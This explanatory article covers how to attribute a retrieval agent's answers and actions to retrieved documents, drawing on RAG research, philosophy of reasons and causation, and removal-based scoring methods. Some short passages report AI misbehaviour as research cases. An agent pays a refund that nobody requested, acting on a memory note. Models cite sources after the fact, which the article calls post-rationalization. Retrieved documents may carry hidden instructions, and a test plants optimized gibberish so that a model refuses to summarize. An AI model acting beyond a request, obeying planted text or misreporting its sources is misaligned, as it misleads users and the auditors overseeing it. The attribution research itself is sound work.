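# What counts as the reason for an AI agent's output when it acts on retrieved documents

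## How a retrieval agent produces an answer or an action

A retrieval agent is a computer program that looks up information before it answers a question or takes an action. It is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The surrounding software sends the model's search queries to a search engine, adds the results to the model's input, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as changing a booking or paying a refund. Companies use retrieval agents to answer questions from internal files and to handle customer service. Web search in consumer chatbots works similarly.

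A retrieval agent's output may be based on a document the search returned, something the model learned in training, an instruction, or a mixture of these. Readers can rarely tell which from the wording alone.

The basic technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model generates text with retrieved documents in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced it to combine the knowledge inside a trained model with a searchable index of Wikipedia. A plain RAG system searches once, before the model starts writing, and the model works with whatever the search returned.

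An agent has more freedom because it can search, read, find that something is missing and search again. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", where a tool is any operation outside the model that the model can request. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, tested this on BRIGHT, a set of hard questions from the StackExchange forums. Recall at rank one, meaning how much of the relevant material appears in first place, was 8.4% with a single search and 49.6% when a Claude model could use the same search engine in a loop. The loop also makes an output harder to trace, because the documents in the model's input now depend partly on what the model wrote earlier.

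### One request, step by step

In an invented case, a customer of an online shop asks for a refund on a 45-day-old order. The shop's agent has a tool that searches internal documents and another that pays refunds.

The shop's developers write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation, and a description of each tool. Both are in the model's input before the customer types anything, and the customer's message is then added. The context is all the text in the model's input when it produces an output. Only the context, the trained model and some randomness in how it picks words can shape the output.

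The model first reasons, in a sentence or two, that the order is 45 days old, so the length of the refund period matters. Then it writes a search query, such as "refund period after purchase". *Agentic-R* (2026) treats this as the basic turn of a search agent. The agent reasons about what information is still missing and writes a query, the search engine returns passages, and those passages become part of the context for the next round of reasoning.

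The model does not perform the search. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it only emits a structured request made up of the tool's name and some arguments. The shop's own software runs the search and then sends the model a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. So each turn starts from the record so far. (Anthropic's servers can also run certain tools themselves, web search among them. Several searches may then happen before the developer's software receives anything, though the reply does list what ran and what came back.)

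In the refund case the search returns three documents:

- D1, the shop's refund policy, which allows refunds for 60 days;
- D2, a page of frequently asked questions, which repeats the 60-day rule;
- D3, a note on shipping times, which has no bearing on refunds.

Real systems tend to return more, and in a less convenient form. The search tool that Suresh and colleagues built accepts up to five queries per call and returns up to ten results for each, every result with a snippet, a title and a reference number. The model can use that number to search for a phrase inside a document or to open the document in windows of 1,800 lines. Often only the snippet enters the context, so a document's presence among the results doesn't mean that the model had its full text.

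With D1, D2 and D3 in its context, the model reasons that 45 is less than 60 and outputs a request to the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The shop's software pays the refund and returns a short confirmation, which enters the next context as the documents did. The model then produces ordinary text instead of a tool request, and the loop ends. The customer gets a message that the refund is on its way because the shop refunds orders up to 60 days old, with a citation to D2.

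That citation is generated text, like the rest of the message. Suresh and colleagues instruct their model to cite every time it uses information from a tool's output. Such instructions make citations likely, but they do not make the software record which result the model drew on.

Two tool calls is below the average in the *AgenticRAG* tests, where models made between four and five per BRIGHT question. The software allows up to 15 rounds, then forces an answer from whatever the context holds. Long sessions can also reach the context's maximum size. When a conversation reaches 128,000 tokens (the word-sized or smaller chunks in which models handle text), the same software makes the model write a summary and name the references worth keeping, then deletes the text of the other tool results. This was rare on BRIGHT, happening between one and six times per hundred questions, but Anthropic describes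 such summarizing, which it calls compaction, as typically the first remedy for tasks that run for hours. Afterwards, a fact from a deleted document can still reach the output through the model's summary, and an investigator who looks only at the final context will not find the document.

### From the context to the next word

The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in the context. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The software picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Explanations, citations and tool requests are all produced this way. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same input gives the same output. Most systems add some randomness, so two runs on identical documents can differ, and anyone comparing runs with and without a document has to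 allow for that.

The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of them given the context and the tokens already written. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms and add them up:

log p(output | context) = log p(token 1 | context) + log p(token 2 | context, token 1) + …

Suppose an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its probability is the product of these, 0.36, and its log-probability, using natural logarithms, is about −1.02. If the log-probability falls by 3, the output has become about 20 times less likely. Log-probability is useful because it can reveal changes that don't show in the text. For example, a model may write the same sentence after a document is removed, but with a much lower probability. Some companies make these numbers available. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* shows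 how to get the log-probability of each output token through the company's API, the interface that outside software uses to call a model.

The probabilities come from a long calculation inside the model. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in some large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token's position the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for one layer, which in simplified notation is

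h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ. Once the last layer has made its addition, the model converts the stream at the final position into the probabilities for the next token.

The attention term is the sum of what several attention heads contribute. A head moves information from one token's stream to another's. Each token yields a query, a key and a value, and the better a later token's query fits an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head brings forward. Within a single run of the model, D1 can affect the words of the refund message only through these heads. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, and Barolo notes that these networks contain about two-thirds of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The final vector is the sum of all these contributions, so a token such as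 "60" looks the same in the output whether an attention head carried it over from a document or the weights would have produced it anyway.

The key-value cache also matters for tracing. The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens there so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes this cache as a transient memory that exists only while the model is running. It holds more than a copy of the words, since the same question can leave different entries depending on which document the model processed before it (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, *Context or Knowledge*, 2026).

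### Where the content can come from

A statement in a retrieval agent's output can come from a retrieved document or from any other part of the context, since the attention heads have equal access to all of it. The context also includes the user's request, the system prompt and the agent's own earlier reasoning. Once the model has written "the policy allows 60 days" in its reasoning, it can copy the figure from that sentence into the final message and no longer needs D1 or D2. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes from past sessions that the software later puts back into the context.

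Users see little of the text an agent works from. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says that the user's message is only a small part of what the model receives. The company's staff read records of their own work with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found single requests that contained contradictory instructions, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another to add no comments. This happened because the system prompt, stored guidance files and the user had each contributed instructions. A retrieved document can also contain instructions, including ones that someone has hidden there.

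The model can also draw on parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can produce without any document. This knowledge is stored in the weights and ends at roughly the date when the developers finished collecting training data, so it can't include a rule that the shop adopted last month, though it can easily include an old rule that many websites have copied.

An experiment by Afendulev and colleagues shows that you can't always tell from a model's answer whether it came from a document or from the model's weights. They took 155 simple facts, wrote several one-sentence documents for each, and put the matching question to four models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. They told the models to use a relevant document even where it contradicted their knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. Asked for the capital of France after reading "The capital of France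 is Tokyo", a model answers "Tokyo", which must have come from the document. After reading "Snow melted slowly on the hills" or a sentence about the capital of Canada, it answers "Paris", which must have come from the weights. After "The capital of France is Paris" it also answers "Paris", but this could have come from either the document or the weights. The models behaved dependably, with at least 92% of runs going as expected in nearly every condition.

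Those were one-word answers to questions with well-known answers. An action has more parts, and its content can come from more places. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-service agent that is asked for news of a delayed shipment and instead issues a refund, which the request did not call for. By their analysis, the agent did this because of a note in its memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings from customers. They constructed the example, but it is not far-fetched. The record shows no error, the customer is probably pleased, and a reader who looked only at the request and the outcome would have no reason to open the memory file.

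### What was the reason for the refund?

The shop's agent refunded a 45-day-old order and cited D2. D2 supports the message, since the 60-day rule follows from its text, but D1 contains the same rule. The model may have taken the figure from D1 and cited D2 because it was the friendlier page to link to, or it may have used both. It might also have granted the refund with neither document in its context, because so much of the customer-service writing on the web ends with a refund. Neither the message nor the citation shows each document's causal contribution, which is how much the outcome would change if that document were missing.

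The customer, or a member of staff checking the message, might want to know whether the claim about 60 days has a trustworthy source. Afendulev and colleagues observe that this matters most when a document updates or contradicts what the model learned. A developer might want to know what to fix. If the shop shortens the period to 30 days and the agent keeps paying at 45, the fault could lie in a stale FAQ page, a memory note or the model's learned behavior, and each needs a different fix.

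An auditor may have narrower questions about the same action. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking agent that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the passenger's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the passenger's first message, so "what was this based on?" has two correct answers. Liu and colleagues add that auditors often have only API access to the model and can't see its weights or residual stream.

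An agent that can grant a refund can also refuse one, and a customer who is refused needs to know what to dispute. If the agent misread the order date, the customer needs to make a different complaint than if the shop forgot to update its policy page.

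## Deciding which kind of reason to look for

Someone who asks why the shop's agent granted the refund may want to know which documents support the message the customer received, which document caused the message, or which document the model cited. Anyone can confirm by reading D1 and D2 that both support the message, but reading them can't show which document caused it. The model cited D2, but that may not be the document that caused the message.

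### Support, cause and citation

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that researchers were using "attribution" for two different things. People who worked on citations meant finding a source that backs up an output, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. People who studied training data meant finding the training examples that influenced the output, which it calls contributive attribution.

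Corroborative attribution compares a statement with a source. A strict standard requires the source to contain the same words, while looser standards accept a paraphrase or any text from which the statement follows. The result doesn't depend on the model, so D1 and D2 would support the refund message equally well if another model or a clerk had written it.

Contributive attribution compares the model with a counterfactual version that never had the source. Worledge and colleagues define this for training data, so their counterfactual is a model trained without the document. For a retrieved document, the natural counterpart is a run without the document in the context.

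They also distinguish changes in an output's content from changes in its wording. For example, a model might say the Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers. If it would answer "at least 3,000 kilometers" without a certain source, that source contributed to the claim. If it would answer "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because the claim is the same. A measure based only on the probability of the original wording could show a change in both cases. For a refund agent, content usually matters more than wording, because nobody audits how it phrases an apology.

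Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, put support and cause together. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the cited document is one that the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Citation correctness measures only whether the cited document supports the answer. To show why that isn't enough, Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One document in its context states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model might take the answer from the first document and cite it, or it might already know the answer from training and then look for a document that agrees. The text and citation are the same either way, but in the second case the model is right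 for the wrong reason. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and one of their experiments suggests that it is common. It can also lead a model to cite the nightlife document just because the word "Berlin" appears there, though a reader can catch that mistake.

The refund message's citation of D2 meets the conditions of retrieval and support, but the causal one is still open.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that motivate

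Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favor of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on. In one of its examples, a British finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister's motivating reason might instead be that her husband sells low-sugar drinks.

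The encyclopedia adds explanatory reasons, using the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. His belief can explain the killing, but her infidelity can't, because it never happened. An agent can make a similar mistake. Suppose D1 and D2 both gave the period as 30 days, and the model misread the figure in D1 as 60. No document would then support the refund, but D1 would still have caused it. An auditor who searched only for support might conclude that the agent had invented the rule.

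A person can also have two good reasons and act on only one of them. Donald Davidson emphasized this point in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", where he argued that the reasons for which people act are causes of their actions. Similarly, D1 and D2 were both available to the agent, but perhaps only one affected its output.

### When a belief rests on a reason

The philosophical work closest to the problem of citations is about the epistemic basing relation, which connects a belief to the reason for which a person holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most philosophers give a causal analysis, on which a belief is based on a reason if the reason produced or sustains the belief in an appropriate way.

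"Appropriate" is hard to define. In one of Alvin Plantinga's examples, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence for that belief. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and a search agent can easily produce something similar. Suppose a snippet from D2 leads the agent to search for the full policy, the search returns D1, and the model copies "60" from D1. The agent retrieved D2, D2 supports the message, and D2 causally affected it. A citation of D2 therefore meets all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions as worded, even though the figure came from D1.

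Kevin McCain proposed in 2012 that only direct causes should count. This handles the case of Sylvia, but it also means that a conclusion reached through a chain of inferences rests only on the last link. McCain accepts that the conclusion merely "depends" on the earlier ones. If an agent copied "60 days" from its own earlier reasoning, its basis would be that sentence rather than the policy, though most auditors would want the policy.

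The best-known objection to causal accounts is a story that Keith Lehrer published in 1971. All the evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth murder because he has faith in fortune-telling cards. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client's innocence, and he recognizes that it does. But he badly wants to believe that one man killed all eight victims, so the proof alone could not have convinced him, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought that the lawyer nevertheless knows that his client is innocent. If he does, his belief is based on a proof that didn't cause it.

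Alvin Goldman objected that if the cards alone fix the belief, it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows anything. Another reply is that the story is impossible, or at least psychologically incredible, because someone who accepts the premises and sees that the conclusion follows already believes it. That reply has less force for language models because, as Wallat and colleagues note, earlier work found that models rely heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks but generate it after the fact in others.

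A model that had learned about Berlin before retrieval and then cited the right page is in much the same position as the lawyer. Wallat and colleagues require a causal effect, so they implicitly side with Goldman.

Marshall Swain tried to accommodate Lehrer with a counterfactual account. On his view, a belief also rests on a reason that would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent, and he argued that the lawyer's proof qualifies. Joseph Tolliver objected with the example of a physics student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period. She could have worked out the length from the period, so on Swain's view her belief about the length seems to rest on her belief about the period, even though she inferred the period from the length. Swain's view would also count an unused D2 in the agent's context as a reason for the output, because D2 would have supplied the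 figure if D1 had been missing.

On doxastic accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that the reason is good evidence for it. The lawyer meets this condition, since he believes the proof is good evidence for his belief. But so does Ezekiel, an imaginary cult member whose leader has convinced him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be odd to conclude that Ezekiel's belief about the weather rests on his belief in God. The condition also seems to exclude young children, who seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence.

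Keith Korcz allows either route, but he requires that a person's belief about a reason have the right causes. Ezekiel's belief doesn't meet this requirement because it came from the cult leader. By the same standard, a model's statement that it relied on D2 would count only if D2 and the answer had together caused the statement, not if it came from a general habit of citing FAQ pages.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists two further accounts that resemble things people do with language models. On a dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. Removing a document and rerunning the model roughly tests this. On the other account, the basis of a belief depends on what the person would say in its defense if asked. The obvious parallel is a source report, which is the text a model produces when asked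 where its answer came from.

The technical definitions therefore rest on different accounts, and they can give different results for the same citation. For example, a model might have both D1 and D2 in its context, take the figure from D1, and cite D2.

| What the investigator establishes | Account it presupposes | Result for D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | None, since it concerns normative reasons only | D2 counts |
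| Causal contribution, by removing one document | Counterfactual or dispositional | D2 doesn't count, but D1 may not either, because D2 could replace it |
| Citation faithfulness | Causal, with support added | The citation is unfaithful |
| Source report | Doxastic, or what the subject would say | D2 counts |

### Whether a model has reasons at all

Some philosophers would object to the whole comparison. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing relations. Models sometimes act correctly while giving a faulty explanation, and sometimes give a sound explanation without acting well, so the action doesn't happen because of the explanation. According to *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a model selects among alternatives by likelihood, consistency or some external score, and never recognizes a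 reason as a reason.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that such criticism confuses explaining an answer with reporting the mechanism behind it. On this view, people want an explanation to give considerations that, if true, would make sense of the answer. A model can supply those without access to its own workings, just as people do without access to the workings of their brains.

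The comparison with brains is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know what caused a refund, because D2 makes sense of the refund whether or not it had any effect. The skeptics' argument is limited too, since a mismatch between a model's actions and its explanations is a reason to distrust the explanations but doesn't settle whether some document caused the action. An investigator can find out that D1 changed the output without deciding whether the model has beliefs. That finding is about causes, and it would take a further argument to show that the agent granted the refund for that reason in the sense that a clerk would have.

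### Necessary, sufficient and actual causes

Courts often use a "but-for" test of causation. Under this test, D1 caused the refund if the agent would not have paid without D1. A document that passes this test is necessary. A document is sufficient if the agent would have paid with that document alone.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, define both notions by whether the answer is correct. A passage is necessary if removing it from the full context makes the answer wrong, and sufficient if a small set of passages that includes it is enough to recover the answer. Sufficiency also needs a comparison with no documents. A model that grants refunds by default would grant one with only D3, the shipping note, in its context, so D3 would look sufficient. Trinh and colleagues therefore subtract the model's accuracy without any context.

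The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, such as when D1 and D2 are each enough to produce the refund. If you remove either document, the agent still pays because of the other. By the test, neither document caused the refund, although the agent would have refused it if both were removed.

Pre-emption is a different problem, in which a backup exists but is never used. Suppose the search returns only titles, and the agent opens D1, finds the rule and stops. If D1 had been missing, the agent would have opened D2 and paid anyway. D1 therefore fails the but-for test again, even though the agent never opened D2. In the standard illustration, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits it first, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

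Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition for such cases in *Causes and Explanations*, first published in 2001. It concerns actual causation, meaning the causes of a particular event, as opposed to general truths such as that smoking causes cancer. They describe a situation with variables, and with equations that fix how each variable depends on others, and then work out what would happen if some of the values were different. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition. In plain words, something is an actual cause of an outcome if:

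1. it and the outcome both happened;
2. there are some other facts (possibly none) such that, if those facts stay as they actually were and the candidate cause changes, the outcome doesn't happen;
3. no smaller part of the candidate would pass the same test.

The agent that opens one document at a time follows three equations. It opens D1 if D1 exists, it opens D2 if D2 exists and it has not opened D1, and it pays the refund if it has opened either. In fact it opened D1 and left D2 closed. If we remove D1 while keeping D2 closed, the agent does not pay, so D1 is an actual cause. If we remove D2 instead, the agent still pays whatever else we hold fixed, so D2 is not an actual cause.

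Now put both documents in the context, each sufficient:

refund = max(D1, D2)

where 1 means present, or paid, and 0 means absent, or not paid. No fact held fixed will make D1 alone matter. Only removing both documents brings the refund to 0, so the cause is the pair, and each document is part of a cause. Under the original definition each would be a cause by itself, because that version allows an investigator to imagine D2 away while testing D1.

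The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for the route by which an outcome came about (through one source, through the other, or through both) can turn parts of a cause into full causes. He considers this a virtue, because an investigator who includes those variables cares about the route. He also admits that he knows no way to prove a definition of causation right, and that one can at best show it is useful. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts the 2015 version of his definition and uses pre-emption and overdetermination as its two test patterns. Agents usually have some randomness, so a definition for systems where the same causes can have different effects, such as the one developed in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), may fit them better.

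Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling toward her survives because she ducked, but the boulder didn't save her life. Similarly, an agent might retrieve an outdated page that gives the refund period as 14 days. Because the page contradicts D1, the agent searches again, finds a notice that the page is void, and answers "60 days". The answer depended on the extra search, and the extra search depended on the outdated page, but the agent would have given the same answer without that page. An investigator who traces an action back one link at a time therefore also has to test whether the action depended on the first link.

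Mueller notes that when several components inside a neural network are causes, they usually add up instead of being fully redundant, so each has some measurable effect. If documents behave the same way, removing D1 might lower the probability of the refund message even when the output text doesn't change.

### The text or the knowledge

Trinh and colleagues raise a further choice, between asking whether a passage's text affected the output and asking whether the knowledge it carries did. The answers can differ when the model learned the same thing in training. In their example, a user asks about `df.append()`, a command in the programming library pandas, and a passage in the context correctly states that it works in version 1.x. If the model already knows this, removing the passage changes nothing, and a method that measures the effect of removal gives it a score near zero. The score alone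 doesn't show whether the passage was irrelevant or redundant.

They argue that a passage that helps the model answer correctly should get a high score even if the weights already contain the same information. They check whether the passage helps by using a version of the model that has not yet trained on the material. One of their worries is that a system that relies on low scores may discard a passage that someone needs to verify the answer.

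This makes contribution somewhat more like support, because it can credit a passage that the model in question never used. The definition also requires the answer to be correct, so it is a poor fit for a case where a stale FAQ page led to a wrong refund. A developer who wants to know whether editing D1 will change what the agent does should ask about the text. Asking about the knowledge is more useful for someone deciding which documents to keep as evidence for an answer.

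### Which part of the action

An action usually contains several decisions. In the airline case that Liu and colleagues describe, the rule behind the cancellation and the reservation number in it come from different places, so a method that looks for the single most important document will miss at least one of them. They address this by making the auditor's question an input to the analysis. The question may concern the policy behind an action, the origin of a value in it, how an earlier failure spread, or the source of unsafe behavior. Their benchmark, A3Bench, covers all four.

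For each question, Liu and colleagues separate the source, where the relevant basis first takes effect, from the intermediate steps that carry, transform or apply it. This avoids the difficulty with McCain's direct causes, since the policy remains the source and the agent's own note is an intermediate step. They add that they trace the visible record and do not establish what happened inside the model.

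They also pair the real action with an alternative that lacks only the part in question, such as going ahead without committing to that reservation number. The pairing is useful even to someone who never runs their method, because people can ask different questions about the same tool call. The answer to "Why did the agent pay this refund instead of refusing it?" is probably a policy, while the answer to "Why did it pay this order instead of another?" is probably an order number in the customer's message.

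### Stating the question

Before running any test, an investigator can write the question down as follows.

1. Pick one part of the output and the alternative to it, for example paying the refund as opposed to refusing it.
2. Choose between support, cause and source report. A customer who wants to check the 60-day rule needs support, while a developer with a bug to fix needs the cause.
3. List the candidates, including those that are not retrieved documents: the system prompt, the customer's message, memory notes and the model's parametric knowledge.
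4. Decide how to treat redundant sources. If D1 and D2 could each have produced the refund, the plan has to include removing both together, and it has to state whether an unused backup counts.
5. Choose between the text of a document and the knowledge it carries.
6. Decide whether the answer should be the original source or the last step before the action.
7. Write down what result would show that the suspected source was not responsible.

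Suppose the shop is about to cut its refund period to 30 days, and the developer wants to know which pages to edit. The developer can ask whether the agent would still have refunded this 45-day-old order, instead of refusing it, if the text of D1, of D2, or of both had given the period as 30 days, with the system prompt, the customer's message and the memory notes unchanged. "Why did the agent give the refund?" is too vague to test. If the agent still gives the refund after both pages change, editing them will not be enough, and the developer should look next at the memory notes, the system prompt and the model's parametric knowledge.

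## Finding which documents changed the output

To measure how much a document affected the output, an investigator can remove it from the context and run the model again. This removal test has four steps.

1. Cut the context into units, such as documents, paragraphs or sentences.
2. Fix the output. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software feeds it the original one and records the probability that the model assigns to each token.
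3. Remove one or more units and repeat the calculation.
4. Subtract the new log-probability from the original one.

If the investigator holds the output fixed, they don't have to judge whether two differently worded messages give the same answer. The fixed output can be a whole message, a single statement in it, or a tool request such as the one that issued the refund.

### One document at a time

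The simplest version is leave-one-out, which removes each unit in turn and puts it back before removing the next. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define a unit's score as

LOO(i) = log p(output | context) − log p(output | context without unit i)

Suppose the shop's search had returned only D1, the refund policy, and D3, the shipping note. If the probability of a refund is 0.9 with D1 and 0.2 without it, D1 scores ln 0.9 − ln 0.2, or about 1.50. The refund is 4.5 times as likely with D1 as without it. If removing D3 doesn't change the probability, D3 scores 0.

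Leave-one-out tests whether a unit is necessary. The matching test for sufficiency gives the model one unit and nothing else. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe a version that ranks units by the probability of the output with each one alone. To allow for refunds that the agent would grant anyway, it is better to subtract the result with no documents:

SUF(i) = log p(output | unit i alone) − log p(output | no documents)

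The sufficiency test fails when the model has to combine facts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither text alone would make that answer likely, so both get low scores. Leave-one-out handles this case well because removing either text breaks the inference, but it fails when either of two texts would be enough on its own.

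### The refund with two policy pages

In the original case the search returned D1, D2 (the FAQ page that repeats the 60-day rule) and D3. Suppose that the probability of a refund is 0.2 with neither policy page in the context, and 0.9 with D1, D2 or both. D3 makes no difference. Plain probabilities are easier to follow here than logarithms:

- Removing D1 costs 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.
- Removing D2 costs 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.
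- Removing D3 costs 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.
- Removing D1 and D2 together costs 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Leave-one-out therefore gives the refund policy the same score as the note on shipping times, even though the two policy pages together account for most of the probability of a refund.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by adding documents instead of removing them. Imagine that the documents enter an empty context one at a time. Each document gets credit for the increase in probability when it enters, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Three documents can enter in six orders:

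| Order of entry | Added by D1 | Added by D2 | Added by D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, D2, D3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| D1, D3, D2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| D3, D1, D2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| D2, D1, D3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D2, D3, D1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D3, D2, D1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Whichever policy page is added first raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and adding the other then has no effect. D1 comes before D2 in three of the six orders, so its value is (3 × 0.7) / 6 = 0.35. D2 has the same value.

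*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) notes that this is the only rule that meets four standard conditions. The table shows three of them. The shares add up to the total effect (0.35 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.7), documents that contribute equally get equal shares, and a document that never adds anything gets 0.

Equal shares mean that D1 and D2 were interchangeable in their effect on the probability of a refund. The model may still have copied the figure from D1 and ignored D2, so the shares don't show how much of the answer came from each. D1's share of 0.35 also doesn't predict what happens if the shop deletes it, since the probability would stay at 0.9. The shares also depend on the number of copies. If seven pages contained the 60-day rule, each would get 0.1, and a reader who looked only for high scores might conclude that no document mattered much.

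A less obvious problem is that Shapley values can't distinguish two documents that repeat each other from two that the model needs together. Suppose instead that D1 gives the refund period, D2 gives the delivery date from which the shop counts it, and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9 only when the model has both. Now the page that enters second gets the credit, and the average is again 0.35 each. The simpler tests tell the two situations apart:

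| Test | Either page is enough | Both pages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, for each page | 0 | 0.7 |
| Each page alone, compared with no documents | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each page | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With so few documents, it is best to run every combination and report the probabilities themselves. Three documents have only eight combinations, but six have 64 and 20 have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore treats exact Shapley values as feasible only for small sets of documents. Larger sets need sampling, usually by averaging over a random sample of orders.

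### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that removes many units at once and works out afterwards how much each one mattered. It works like this:

1. Split the context into units, usually sentences.
2. Make a random selection in which each unit has an even chance of staying in or dropping out.
3. Run the model on what is left and record the probability of the original output.
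4. Repeat with new random selections, 32 times or more.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the probability from the list of units that stayed in.
6. Read the weights in the formula as the units' scores.

The formula is linear:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is 1 if unit i stayed in and 0 if it dropped out. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, while a linear formula can produce any number.

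Estimating a weight for each sentence in a 98-sentence context would normally take more than 32 runs. The method can work with 32 because it uses LASSO, a kind of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero. LASSO is suitable only if few sentences matter. The researchers removed sentences one by one from news articles and Wikipedia pages and found that this condition usually held. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

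One of their tests shows that a removal test can find causes that a search for supporting text would miss. They had planted strings of optimized gibberish in Wikipedia articles to make a small model, Phi-3-mini, refuse to summarize them. For the article on Tupper Lake, a village in New York, the highest-scoring sentence was about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, rather than the planted string. The model refused to summarize this article even without the gibberish. The sentence about the protester seems to have caused the refusal, although no one would say it "supports" one.

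The refund case is harder for ContextCite. If every combination of documents comes up equally often, and we ignore the small effect of the LASSO penalty, the best linear fit gives D1 and D2 a weight of about 1.79 each and D3 a weight of 0. Turned back into probabilities, its predictions are wrong everywhere:

| Policy pages in the context | Actual probability of a refund | Predicted by the linear formula |
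|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The formula has to give D2 the same effect whether or not D1 is present, but in this case D2's effect depends entirely on whether D1 is present. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected problems when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few of the random removals out of the fitting and checking whether the fitted formula predicts their effects.

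### Scoring the methods

Researchers mostly grade these methods with two measures, both of which involve further removals. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k units that a method ranks highest:

top-k drop = log p(output | context) − log p(output | context without the k highest-scoring units)

A bigger drop means the method found units that mattered more. In the refund case, the top-1 drop is 0 for every method because no single document is necessary. The top-2 drop is 1.50 for any method that ranks D1 and D2 above D3.

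The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. The investigator makes random removals and, for each one, adds up the scores of the units that stayed in. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities, so 1 means the sums put every removal in the right order. Over all eight combinations of D1, D2 and D3, the Shapley values have an LDS of about 0.82. They correctly rank the cases with no policy page last, but wrongly predict a higher probability with two policy pages than with one. Leave-one-out gives every document a score of 0, so it produces no ranking.

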